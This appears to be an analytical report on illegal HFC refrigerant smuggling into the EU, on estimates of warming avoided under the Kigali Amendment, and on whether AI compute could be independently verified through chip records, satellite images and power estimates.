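| R-449A | 22.35 | 55 | 52 |

The R-404A on offer cost less than the quota alone, so it was probably illegal unless the sellers had obtained gas or quota earlier at much lower prices. The other three offers were priced above the cost of quota, so their prices are much weaker evidence that the gas was illegal.

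Quota has become valuable because supply has fallen faster than demand. Between 2014 and 2025, the average prices that gas distributors paid for four common HFCs rose to 10 to 15 times their original level. Most HFCs on the EU market, legal or illegal, come from China, and prices outside the EU are much lower.

National taxes can add to the incentive. Spain has taxed HFCs by their GWP since 2014, which roughly doubles the price of HFC-134a, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *More Chilling Than Ever* (2024). One trader told its investigators that he listed France as the destination of his shipments to avoid the Spanish tax.

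### How the gas gets in

In the first years of the EU's phase-down, smugglers could import HFCs openly. Customs officers could not see in real time how much quota a company had left, and some offices had no access to the quota register. For example, an importer with quota for 5,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, enough for about 1.3 tonnes of R-404A, could have landed 1.2 tonnes at each of five ports, and every shipment would have looked lawful to the officer who checked it.

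Other smugglers abuse the EU's transit rules, which let goods cross its territory on their way to a country outside it without full customs checks. They declare HFCs as in transit, unload them inside the EU and then report that the gas has left. In 2022 the Spanish authorities found a network that had used this method to bring Chinese HFCs in through the port of Valencia. They arrested 27 people and seized 110 tonnes of gas worth €11 million. The network had disguised some of its sales as holidays booked through a fake travel agency.

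Some smugglers label HFCs as hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer refrigerants with very low GWPs, because the EU does not require quota for HFOs. A trader in Türkiye told the Environmental Investigation Agency that his company relabelled HFCs as HFO-1234yf, which is widely used in car air conditioning. In April 2023 Spanish police arrested a trader whose R-404A had arrived from Türkiye under that label. Investigators also heard of shipments declared as empty cylinders.

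An EU ban that took effect in January 2025 has given sellers inside the EU a newer reason to mislabel gas. It prohibits servicing refrigeration equipment with newly made gas that has a GWP of 2,500 or more. Reclaimed gas, which specialists have recovered from old equipment and cleaned, remains legal for this purpose until 2030. Some traders therefore sell new R-404A, which the ban covers, as reclaimed gas. Others sell it as R-449A, a legal blend with about a third of its GWP. In one Polish case, a supplier offered a tonne of cheap R-449A, but the environmental group Prozon tested it and found that it was R-404A. New gas sold as reclaimed is harder to detect with a test, because good reclaimed gas should be almost as pure as new gas.

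Smugglers hide smaller quantities in vehicles. Bulgarian traders said they paid bus and truck drivers to carry up to about ten cylinders at a time. In June 2026, Polish officers at the border with Belarus found more than 80 litres of R-404A and HFC-134a in modified liquefied petroleum gas cylinders, according to Refindustry's *EIA reports refrigerant smuggling cases ahead of Montreal Protocol meeting* (2026).

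Smugglers often bring HFCs in through a country with weaker checks, such as Bulgaria or Romania, and then sell them across the EU. EU law requires proof of quota only when the gas first enters the market, so if police find a cylinder of R-404A in a Milan warehouse and suspect it is illegal, the seller does not have to show which quota covered it.

Germany closed part of this gap in 2021 by requiring everyone in the supply chain to document that their HFCs are linked to quota. The law puts the burden of proof on the seller, but it applies only in Germany.

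### What undercover investigators found

The Environmental Investigation Agency has published four reports on the illegal HFC trade in Europe since 2019. The first described companies openly importing HFCs without quota. Poland and Bulgaria were the main entry points. Chinese gas arrived through Russia and Ukraine in the north and through Türkiye and Albania in the south.

The 2021 report found that Romania had become an important entry point after Polish and Bulgarian authorities tightened enforcement. It described networks that abused the transit rules and bribed customs officers. The group gave its evidence to the Romanian authorities before publication. A Romanian news outlet later reported that some cases had gone to court, but the group could not find out what happened to them.

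For the 2024 report, undercover investigators spent two years contacting traders in Spain, Bulgaria and Türkiye. They found 57 places online that sold HFCs in Spain and spoke to 12 traders who could supply more than five tonnes. Nine of the 12 offered disposable cylinders, which the EU has banned since 2007. In Bulgaria they identified 31 suspected sellers, 28 of whom advertised disposable cylinders. One trader quoted about €140 for a 12-kilogram bottle of HFC-134a without an invoice and €266 with one. That difference is too large to be sales tax alone, and several traders said that gas sold without an invoice had no quota.

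Because the investigators looked for suspicious sellers, their results show that illegal gas was easy to find but not what share of all sales it made up. The same limitation applies to the group's analysis of 50 Facebook advertisements posted in Poland between July 2025 and January 2026, all of which it suspected were illegal. Eighteen offered disposable cylinders. R-404A in refillable cylinders cost an average of €21 per kilogram, about a third of the price of quota.

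### Italy in 2025

The latest investigation focused on Italy, which reported more HFC seizures in 2024 than any other EU country. Investigators approached importers, distributors and online sellers. Salespeople told them much of what follows, and no court has tested these claims.

A man acting for Halpha Refrigerant, an Albanian company, offered R-404A and other HFCs for €30 to €35 per kilogram. The Environmental Investigation Agency suspects that the company imports new R-404A without quota and sells it as reclaimed. The man also claimed that Halpha had half the HFC market in southern Italy and had turned over €15 million in five years. At his prices, Halpha would have sold at most 100 tonnes a year, so the southern Italian market would be no more than 200 tonnes. EU companies were supplied with 41,457 tonnes of HFCs in 2024, according to Cooling Post's *EU phase-out remains on track*, so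 he was almost certainly exaggerating Halpha's share.

Halpha's signs and a website named the Italian company Arvisa as its distributor. In March 2025, Italian authorities seized 14 tonnes of HFCs without quota. The environment ministry linked the seizure to Arvisa and asked the European Commission to cancel the company's quota. Arvisa was on the Commission's list of quota holders for 2025 but not for 2026. The company denied knowingly importing new gas and selling it as reclaimed, or putting gas on the market outside the rules. It produced import documents describing the gas as reclaimed but did not explain its relationship with Halpha.

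A representative of Carma Metal, another Italian distributor, said it sold 6,000 to 7,000 cylinders a year, although its parent company, Tecno Polgas, had quota for only about 3,200. He also said the company invoiced new R-404A as a different refrigerant. Neither company was on the 2025 list of quota holders. Both rejected the allegations and said they followed the rules.

At a third company, Puglia Oxygen, a junior employee offered 200 kilograms of new R-404A and said he would have to put another product on the invoice. A more senior colleague withdrew the offer when investigators asked about it in person. The group gave all the companies a chance to respond but published no reply from Puglia Oxygen.

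Salespeople have reason to boast to a possible customer, so their figures deserve little weight. Their descriptions of how the trade works are more credible because they match the methods police have found in seizures.

### How large is the illegal trade?

The available estimates come from different groups and measure different things.

| Who produced it | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
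| Environmental Investigation Agency, 2021 | Up to 30 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Illegal HFCs in the EU |
| Fluorinated gas industry, 2022 | Up to 30% of the market | Illegal HFCs in Europe |
| Italian industry associations | Nearly half | Refrigerant on the Italian market |
| Government of Hesse, Germany, 2019 | About 25% | HFC-134a used by car repair shops in the state |

*European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026), a trade-press article, gives the most recent range for illegal gas, 20 to 40 per cent of the legal market, but does not name a source. Legal sales in 2025 were about 42 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, so this range would mean 8 to 17 million tonnes of illegal gas.

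The EIA's upper estimate of 30 million tonnes would be about 70 per cent of legal sales in 2025, but it covers a time when the legal market was much larger. Legal sales fell by 37 per cent in 2024 alone. The two figures are therefore closer than they seem.

The groups behind the estimates also benefit if governments think the problem is large. Producers lose sales to smugglers, and the industry put its lost profits at up to €640 million a year. The EIA wants companies to stop using HFCs altogether. There was less reason to exaggerate in the Hesse survey, but it covered only one gas and one kind of business. In addition, 68 per cent of respondents did not know whether quota covered the gas they had bought, so the 25 per cent figure is uncertain too.

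Seizures give a minimum figure for the amount of HFCs smuggled. The EIA recorded seizures of 545 tonnes of HFCs in 2020, equivalent to about 1.7 million tonnes of CO2. If illegal trade was then near its upper estimate of 30 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, the authorities caught about 6 per cent of it. Recorded seizures fell to about 250 tonnes in 2023 but rose to about 670 tonnes in 2024. Italy's finance ministry claimed nearly 500 tonnes that year, so much of the increase may reflect more active policing there rather than more smuggling.

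Trade statistics provide clues about smuggling but don't show the total amount. The EIA compared customs records for 2016 to 2022 with the figures that companies reported to the EU's HFC register. According to the customs data, HFC imports rose slightly after 2019 even though the EU cut its quota in 2021. HFO imports jumped that year. Some of those HFOs may have been mislabelled HFCs, but a lower quota should also lead companies to buy more HFOs. Changes to the customs codes in 2022 make it harder to compare individual gases over time.

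### Why the official figures look good

Companies put 2 per cent less HFC on the EU market in 2025 than the law allowed, according to European Environment Agency data reported by Everitt. Sales were 1 per cent below the limit in 2024 and 5 per cent below it in 2023. These figures rely on company reports, which smugglers have no reason to file. EFCTC, which represents fluorocarbon producers, notes that the official report cannot quantify illegal imports.

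Legal sales in 2025 were so close to the limit that even a modest illegal trade would have pushed total sales over it. Illegal sales equal to 20 per cent of legal sales would have put the total about 18 per cent above the limit, and illegal sales equal to 40 per cent would have put it about 37 per cent above.

The EU would still comply with the Kigali Amendment if its 2025 consumption were 17 million tonnes higher. Its consumption would rise from 20 to about 30 per cent of its baseline, which is half the level the treaty currently allows.

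Smuggling can also distort the treaty's world totals. When a Chinese company exports a tonne of HFC-134a, China subtracts that tonne from its reported consumption. If it enters the EU undeclared, the EU does not add it, so no country reports consuming the gas even though it counts toward China's production. If Türkiye records the gas as an import before someone smuggles it onward, Türkiye's reported consumption is too high instead.

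### Do air measurements show the extra gas?

Using air measurements, De Longueville and colleagues found higher HFC emissions in seven north-western European countries in 2023 than the national inventories did. Most of the difference was HFC-143a, a main component of R-404A, the refrigerant that sellers repeatedly offered investigators. The HFC-143a missing from the inventories would correspond to roughly 700 tonnes of R-404A a year. Smuggling could help explain the difference, but the measurements do not establish how much is smuggled.

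But the same difference could arise if old supermarket systems leaked more than the inventories assume, and smuggled HFCs are chemically identical to legal ones. Smuggling had probably begun by 2016, but the inventories for that year were too high, which could have hidden some illegal gas.

The comparison also leaves out Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, where much of the known illegal trade takes place. Better coverage of southern and eastern Europe could reveal unexpected emissions, but investigators would still need invoices and customs records to show that the gas was illegal.

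### What the 2024 Regulation changed

The new rules address several smuggling methods. Every importer needs a licence, and HFCs may enter only through designated customs offices with trained staff. Imported reclaimed gas counts against quota, just as new gas does. New companies must have three years' experience in the trade before they can apply for quota. The ban on disposable cylinders now covers refillable ones if the seller has no system for taking them back, and customs must confiscate banned cylinders.

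The EU single window for customs, which links customs offices to the central F-gas register, should stop importers from using the same quota at several ports. An officer can check how much quota an importer has left before releasing a shipment. Member states had to connect their systems from March 2025, but the Environmental Investigation Agency says Belgium may have been the only one to have done so for F-gases by February 2026.

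Even a complete network would not detect a cylinder hidden in a bus or HFCs labelled as HFOs, because the smugglers would not request quota for the gas. To find these, officers need to open containers and test the gas. The Regulation lets the Commission introduce a system for tracing HFCs after they enter the EU, but it has not yet done so. Such a system would be most useful to police in countries far from the border.

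Each country's maximum fine must be at least five times the market value of the gas, or eight times for repeat offences. For R-404A at €80 per kilogram, five times is €400 per kilogram. A smuggler saves about €63 per kilogram by avoiding the quota, so a €400 fine would outweigh the saving only if the authorities caught about one kilogram in six. If they catch closer to 6 per cent, smuggling is still profitable on average. Losing the gas adds to the smuggler's costs, but courts may impose far less than the maximum fine.

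Criminal penalties could do more to deter smugglers. An EU directive on environmental crime requires countries to make illegal trade in fluorinated gases a crime. They had until 21 May 2026 to put it into national law, but some missed the deadline, according to EFCTC's *Illegal Trade Round-up* (2026). Spain has had some success by combining criminal cases with tax investigations. In October 2025, an inquiry by its tax agency led to the seizure of 53 tonnes of refrigerant and almost €1 million in cash.

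### The quota cut in 2027

The EU will almost halve its HFC quota in 2027, but much of the equipment that needs HFCs will still be running. In 2024 only about 30 per cent of the EU's centralized refrigeration systems, the kind common in supermarkets, used natural refrigerants such as CO2. Centralized systems last 10 to 20 years, and a supermarket commonly needs 400 to 700 kilograms of HFCs a year for top-ups.

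If the price of quota doubled to €32, the quota for a kilogram of R-404A would cost about €125, and smugglers would have twice as much to gain. Even if the illegal trade stayed at 8 to 17 million tonnes, it would equal 38 to 77 per cent of the new legal maximum.

Importers of equipment already filled with HFCs have some protection from the cut, because they have saved up authorizations for more than four times the HFCs they imported in cooling equipment and heat pumps in 2025. But those authorizations do not provide gas for topping up existing systems. Reclaimed HFCs could meet some of that need, but companies reclaimed only 5.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2025, slightly less than in 2024.

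### What other countries can do

The EU depends on exporting countries to stop some shipments before they leave. Governments use a system called informal prior informed consent (iPIC) to check with each other whether a planned shipment is authorized. It began in 2006 and now includes 112 countries and the EU. In 2023–2024 they made 5,834 enquiries, which helped them verify about 250,000 tonnes of controlled substances. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites an estimate that iPIC has kept at least 7,000 tonnes off the illegal market over a decade. That is an average of at least 700 tonnes a year, and European authorities seized about 700 tonnes in 2024.

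But participation is voluntary, and most trade takes place outside the system. At an informal workshop in late 2025, participants repeatedly praised it, but proposals to make it formal met strong resistance. Developing countries also said they had trouble monitoring blends, which do not have individual customs codes.

Countries also report smuggling voluntarily. Between April 2025 and June 2026, 18 countries reported more than 320 cases involving about 751 tonnes of controlled substances, according to Refindustry. Most of the treaty's parties therefore either found no illegal trade or did not report it.

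In Kigali in November 2026, the parties tried to agree on measures against illegal trade and on better licensing, data reporting and information exchange. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they reached no decision, even on extra tools that countries could use voluntarily. They plan to resume the talks in 2027, the year the EU's quota is cut.

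## How much warming will the phase-down avoid?

If every country complies, the Kigali Amendment will avoid roughly 0.1 to 0.3°C of warming by 2100, on top of what market trends and national laws would have avoided anyway. The better-known range of 0.3 to 0.5°C is relative to a world in which nobody limits HFCs. Very little of this warming has been avoided yet, because most of the benefit comes from preventing growth in emissions in later decades.

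### From air conditioners to degrees

To estimate avoided warming, scientists project the temperature effect of HFCs twice, once without controls (the "counterfactual") and once with them, and subtract. Velders, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*, did this for ten HFCs, leaving out HFC-23. Their calculation has five steps:

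1. They project demand. In developed countries it follows population after 2018. In developing countries it grows with the economy until consumption per person reaches the highest level in the developed world, and then it follows population there too.
2. They convert demand into emissions, assuming that a fixed share of the gas in equipment escapes each year. They do this separately for 12 uses in 11 regions and scale the results to match past air measurements.
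3. They convert emissions into concentrations, allowing for how fast each gas breaks down.
4. They multiply each concentration by the heat that the gas traps. The result is radiative forcing, the extra energy held in the climate system, in watts per square metre (W/m²) of the Earth's surface.
5. They use MAGICC6, a simplified climate model that imitates much larger ones, to convert forcing into temperature.

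The Kigali projection cuts each region's consumption to its treaty limit and assumes that substitutes with a GWP of 10 or less meet the rest of the demand. Other projections assume that the world stopped making or emitting HFCs in 2023.

| Scenario | Emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Forcing in 2050 (W/m²) | Warming from HFCs in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, as projected in 2015 | 4.0–5.3 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.28–0.44 |
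| Recent trends and national laws, without Kigali | 1.9–3.6 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.14–0.31 |
| Kigali Amendment, all countries comply | 0.9–1.0 | 0.09–0.10 | About 0.04 |
| No HFC production from 2023 | – | About 0.03 | 0.01 |
| No HFC emissions from 2023 | 0 | About 0.01 | 0.004 |

Subtracting the Kigali projection from the one without controls gives the avoided warming:

Low demand: 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.24°C

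High demand: 0.44 − 0.04 = 0.40°C

HFC controls avoid much less warming by 2050. Under Kigali, HFCs cause about 0.05°C of warming that year from a forcing of 0.09 to 0.10 W/m², or about 0.5°C per W/m². At that rate, the 0.13 to 0.15 W/m² of forcing that controls avoid in 2050 corresponds to about 0.07°C of avoided warming.

The ranges reflect only different assumptions about demand. They leave out uncertainty about leak rates and the climate's response because Velders and colleagues wanted to compare scenarios rather than find the best absolute figure for each.

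### How much of this is due to the treaty?

The second row of the table is a better baseline for judging the amendment itself, because it includes what was already happening without it. Compared with that baseline, the amendment avoids another 0.10 to 0.26°C of warming.

National laws account for only about a quarter of the difference between the first two rows. Rules in the EU, the United States and Japan lower projected emissions in 2050 by 0.4 to 0.5 billion tonnes, out of a total difference of 1.6 to 2.1 billion. Most of the rest comes from a lower forecast for industrial and commercial refrigeration, where companies had adopted R-404A much more slowly than expected.

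Poor data also inflated the 2015 projection, which relied on an estimate that China consumed 6.4 kilotonnes of HFC-143a, the main component of R-404A, in 2013. A later estimate that accounted for exports was 0.8 kilotonnes. Some of the warming that the projection attributed to uncontrolled growth was therefore unlikely even without a treaty.

It is also hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of national laws. Velders and colleagues count every law adopted by the end of 2020 as independent of Kigali, including the American AIM Act, which copies the Kigali schedule. Some companies may also have switched refrigerants early because they expected a treaty. Both points suggest that the estimate of 0.10 to 0.26°C is too low. But governments would probably have passed more HFC laws after 2020 even without the amendment, as the EU's stricter 2024 Regulation suggests. Velders and colleagues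 attribute all those later cuts to the treaty, which would make the estimate too high.

### Where "up to 0.5°C" comes from

The estimate that the phase-down could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming predates the Kigali Amendment. *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing* (Velders, Fahey and colleagues, 2009) projected that uncontrolled emissions would reach 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2050. *The role of HFCs in mitigating 21st century climate change* (Xu, Zaelke and colleagues, 2013) then estimated that replacing high-GWP HFCs could avoid as much as 0.5°C by 2100. One of the 2013 paper's four authors, Durwood Zaelke, was from the advocacy group IGSD.

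Velders, Fahey and colleagues lowered their emissions projection in 2015, using newer data. The treaty's scientists drew on this work in the ozone assessments they publish every four years. In 2018, they projected that HFCs would cause 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming without controls and less than 0.1°C under Kigali. For the 2022 assessment, NOAA reports that compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming, an estimate that excludes HFC-23.

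| Source | Counterfactual | Warming avoided by 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Velders, Fahey and colleagues, 2009 | 5.5–8.8 billion tonnes a year by 2050 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, 2013 | Continued growth in high-GWP HFCs | Up to 0.5 |
| Velders, Fahey and colleagues, 2015 | 4.0–5.3 billion tonnes a year by 2050 | – |
| 2018 ozone assessment | 0.3–0.5°C from HFCs without controls | 0.2–0.4 |
| Velders and colleagues, 2022 | No controls | 0.24–0.40 |
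| Velders and colleagues, 2022 | Recent trends and national laws | 0.10–0.26 |
| 2022 ozone assessment | No controls | 0.3–0.5 |

The 2022 assessment's range for avoided warming is the same as the 2018 range for all the warming that uncontrolled HFCs would cause. The 2022 assessment may have used a slightly different model, or its range may not subtract the few hundredths of a degree of warming that HFCs would still cause under Kigali. In either case, 0.5°C is the top of the range and assumes fast growth in demand and no HFC laws anywhere, so it does not represent the whole range.

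These estimates are not fully independent, since Velders worked on the early projections and the 2013 paper, and was a lead author of the HFC chapter in the 2018 assessment. A separate projection by Purohit and colleagues in 2020 offers some support. It put 2050 emissions at about 4.3 billion tonnes under the policies in place in 2016, which is within the 2015 range.

Official statements have moved towards the top of the range. In a speech to the 2019 Meeting of the Parties, UNEP said the amendment could avoid up to 0.4°C. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 message for Ozone Day gave up to 0.5°C. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) also gives up to 0.5°C, but for phasing down HFCs in general, and says the schedule agreed in Kigali will deliver most of that.

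In September 2026, the Vietnamese news outlet VnEconomy (2026) reported that UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, had given an even higher figure in her Ozone Day message, saying that full implementation could avoid up to 0.6°C of warming. The report gives no basis for the number, which is above the range in every assessment so far. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), issued for the same day, still cites 0.3 to 0.5°C. The next ozone assessment is not due until the end of 2026, so it could not yet have been a published source for a higher figure. The 0.6°C figure may be an error in translation or reporting, and it is not a usable estimate without a source for the calculation.

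Another official figure has a similar problem. In its tenth-anniversary briefing, the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the secretariat projects that the phase-down will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050. Without the amendment, it expects annual emissions to rise from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. If they rose in a straight line, the total would be:

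30 × (1.45 + 4.26) ÷ 2 ≈ 86 billion tonnes

Countries would have had to stop nearly all emissions in 2020 to avoid more than 80 billion of those tonnes. The amendment avoids about 59 billion if emissions stay near 0.9 billion tonnes a year, as they roughly do in the Kigali projection. The higher figure would make sense only if uncontrolled emissions had risen very steeply at first, or if the figure measures something other than emissions, such as consumption.

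### The claim of "up to 1°C"

Cooling equipment also warms the climate through the electricity it uses. The larger estimate of avoided warming includes the benefit of making that equipment more efficient. In a February 2026 overview, the Ozone Secretariat attributes up to 0.5°C of avoided warming to the amendment alone and about 1°C to the amendment and better efficiency together. Its head, Megumi Seki, made the same distinction at the November meeting in Kigali.

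On a late-2024 page about ratification, the Ozone Secretariat says the amendment itself could avoid up to 1°C of warming if all countries ratify and implement it. The page's opening lines mention efficient technology, but the amendment limits HFCs and doesn't require efficient equipment, so a country can comply fully and still use inefficient air conditioners.

It is practical to phase down HFCs and improve efficiency together because manufacturers often have to redesign a machine to use a new refrigerant and can make it more efficient at the same time, as Zaelke and Osho explain in The Indian Express. The estimate that efficiency gains would avoid as much as a second half degree of warming is less well supported.

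World Refrigeration Day's *Cooling Emissions and Policy Synthesis Report*, a summary of work by UNEP and the International Energy Agency, puts the combined savings at 210 to 460 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent by 2060. Three-quarters of that, or about 158 to 345 billion tonnes, comes from using less electricity. The IPCC's central estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 cause about 0.45°C of warming, so the electricity savings would avoid:

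Low: 158 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 0.07°C

High: 345 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16°C

Even starting from the high estimate, efficiency would need to save about 770 billion tonnes more between 2060 and 2100 to avoid half a degree of warming by 2100. That is 19 billion tonnes a year, about half of the world's current CO2 emissions from fossil fuels. More efficient cooling alone is very unlikely to save that much, particularly as power stations become cleaner and each unit of saved electricity avoids less CO2.

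The claim may come from assuming that doubling the avoided emissions would double the avoided warming. IGSD equates 0.5°C with 420 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in HFCs, but the same mass of CO2 would cause only about 0.19°C. Most HFCs trap their heat within a few decades of release, while the CO2-equivalent unit averages the effect over a century. Efficiency gains could therefore avoid as many tonnes of CO2-equivalent as the HFC phase-down and still avoid far less warming by 2100.

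How much warming the phase-down avoids also depends on policies that many countries have yet to adopt. The Green Cooling Initiative (2026) reports that 134 countries had included cooling in their climate or energy strategies by 2025, but only 54 had what it considers comprehensive policies.

Two other large figures are often quoted alongside these. According to IISD (2025), the Montreal Protocol's original controls on ozone-depleting gases should avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, separately from Kigali. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali +10 Declaration to Advance Global Atmospheric Protection* credits the whole Protocol with avoiding 2.5°C by the end of the century, including up to 0.5°C from Kigali.

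### What has happened so far

Emissions have been lower than the 2015 projection, but they have kept rising. Based on air measurements, HFC emissions in 2017–2019, again excluding HFC-23, were about 20 per cent below that projection. The shortfall varied a lot by gas.

| Gas | Measured emissions compared with the 2015 projection, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|
| HFC-134a | About the same |
| HFC-32 | 19% lower |
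| HFC-125 | 25% lower |
| HFC-143a | 40% lower |

Kigali's first limits took effect only in 2019, so they cannot explain this shortfall. Europe's earlier rules and the faulty Chinese data account for some of it.

Emissions up to 2023 show no clear sign of an extra effect from the treaty. Emissions of all HFCs except HFC-23 were about 0.8 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2019. By 2023, the four gases in the table alone had reached about 0.93 billion, according to the estimates that De Longueville and colleagues used. The 2015 projection was about 1 billion tonnes around 2018, and steady growth towards its 2050 range would have taken it to 1.2 to 1.3 billion in 2023. Measured emissions were roughly a fifth to a quarter below that, about the same shortfall as before Kigali's limits began. This comparison is rough, because the projection need not have grown steadily and the sources use slightly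 different GWP values.

The phase-down should affect emissions later, because world production and consumption of HFCs peaked only in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The temperature benefit so far is tiny. If emissions were 0.3 billion tonnes below the uncontrolled path in each of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, the total reduction would be 2.7 billion tonnes. At IGSD's ratio of 0.5°C per 420 billion tonnes, that corresponds to about 0.003°C. Most of that would be hard to attribute to the amendment.

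In the Kigali projection, HFC emissions in 2050 are 0.9 to 1.0 billion tonnes, close to today's level. By then, the treaty avoids warming mainly by preventing emissions from doubling, tripling or more as hot countries buy air conditioners.

### What could reduce the benefit?

HFC-23 is the most obvious omission from the estimates. According to the treaty's scientists, as cited by IGSD, it caused 15 per cent of the forcing from all HFCs in 2019. Suppose that the unexplained emissions, about 12.1 kilotonnes a year, continue at the same rate from 2023 to 2100. They add 0.98 ppt a year to the air, and about 64 ppt of that would remain in 2100. HFC-23 adds about 0.19 W/m² for every 1,000 ppt:

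64 ÷ 1,000 × 0.19 ≈ 0.012 W/m²

0.012 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006°C

The gap is a serious problem for compliance, but even if it doubled, it would cancel only about a hundredth of a degree of the warming avoided by 2100.

The Kigali projection already includes leaks from old equipment. Velders and colleagues took their leak rates from developed countries' reports, and equipment elsewhere may leak faster. But the treaty caps how much new gas enters the market, so faster leaks would mostly make emissions happen sooner rather than increase the total. The gas that was in equipment in 2023 accounts for only about 0.006°C of warming in 2100, the difference between the last two scenarios in the first table. Recovering it would avoid more warming around mid-century, about 0.01°C.

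Late ratification matters little by itself, since a country's deadlines stay the same whenever it joins. Countries that never join could matter more, because the Kigali projection assumes that every country takes part. The 22 countries still outside the treaty in November 2026 have less than 8 per cent of the world's population. If they accounted for 8 per cent of the warming avoided by the treaty itself and never limited their HFCs, it would avoid 0.01 to 0.02°C less warming. Smuggling into Europe is a smaller risk still, as it amounts to less than 2 per cent of world HFC emissions.

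Compliance by China and India matters far more, and neither country has yet had to make a deep cut. In the high-demand projection without Kigali, China produces 34 per cent of HFC emissions in 2050 and India 19 per cent, together about 1.9 billion tonnes a year. That is twice what the world would emit if every country complied.

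## Could AI activity be checked independently, as HFC emissions are?

Outsiders can check AI activity only in part. Without a developer's consent, they can estimate how many AI chips exist and find many of the largest data centres, but they cannot yet tell what the chips are computing and can easily miss small sites. Methods that would reveal more need access to the developer's buildings, hardware or staff, and most of the technical ones are still unproven.

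### Which AI quantities behave like a gas?

Air measurements work well for HFC-23 because the gas spreads worldwide, lasts for centuries and can be sampled without the consent of the factories that emit it. They also give an emissions total to compare with countries' reports.

No AI quantity has all of these properties. Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips in data centres. The world's chips can be counted and last for years, but they do not spread evenly around the world. A data centre's electricity use and waste heat can be measured from outside, but they leave no lasting trace.

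| Method | What it can detect | Likely error | Developer's consent | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who owns them | No company identified for about a fifth of chips | Not needed, but suppliers' data help | In use by researchers |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and their approximate power | Often up to a factor of 1.4; poor below 10 MW | Not needed | In use by researchers |
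| Outside power meters | Power swings typical of training | Small in simulations, unknown at real sites | Needed for access, unless the power supplier cooperates | Simulations |
| Records made by the chips | Code, data and models used | Potentially very small, if the chips are secure | Needed | Early versions, with weak security |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Unknown | Needed | Research |
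| Inspections and interviews | Undeclared chips, tampering, conflicting accounts | Unknown | Needed | Long used in arms control |
| Outside evaluation of models | What a submitted model can do | Unknown; misses models nobody submits | Needed | Auditors promised by the end of 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Unknown | Not essential, but helpful | Could start within a year |

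### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chip production is the closest AI equivalent to a global emissions total, because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. They report that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million.

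A million chips is only 5 per cent of the total, about the same as the error in the world estimate for HFC-23, but they would fill 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each. Sales records also show who bought a chip, but not where it is now or what it is used for.

Researchers try to find the chips by looking for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how staff search satellite images for outdoor cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, then estimate a site's cooling capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document implied.

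Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Scientists have located 43 per cent of HFC-23 emissions, with a much smaller error. Air measurements of HFCs miss regions without stations, while satellite searches for data centres miss small or unusual buildings anywhere.

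Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A 1 MW site has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Even some large sites are hard to assess, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious outdoor fans.

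### Does a declared chip count match the power supply?

Suppose an operator declares 40,000 B200 chips, which Nvidia rates at 1,000 watts each, and the site's substation suggests it can draw 120 MW. Epoch AI's method allows for cooling and other building needs by dividing the total by 1.4. It then multiplies each chip's rated power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the computing equipment:

120 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 85.7 MW for computing equipment

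85.7 MW ÷ (1,000 W × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

The estimate is 9,000 chips higher than the declaration. But Epoch AI expects only 80 per cent of its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Applying that error gives:

Low: 49,000 ÷ 1.4 = 35,000 chips

High: 49,000 × 1.4 ≈ 69,000 chips

The declared 40,000 chips fall within this range, so the comparison is no evidence of a false declaration. The declaration could still be false, because the site could hold 29,000 undeclared chips. Even if the operators of all 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers declared honestly, about 20 declarations would fall outside their ranges.

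The range assumes that the outsider knows the chip model, but computing capacity per megawatt varies widely between chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has capacity equal to 199,000 H100s on 237 MW of power for computing, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt, as newer chips arrive. At those two rates, the 85.7 MW in the example could support the equivalent of 72,000 or 196,000 H100s. Including the factor of 1.4 widens the range to 51,000–275,000.

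An inspector who could meter the computing equipment directly and check the chip model could estimate the number of chips much more accurately. If this reduced the error to a factor of 1.1, the range would be about 45,000 to 54,000 chips, and the declared 40,000 would look doubtful. But the inspector would need the operator's consent.

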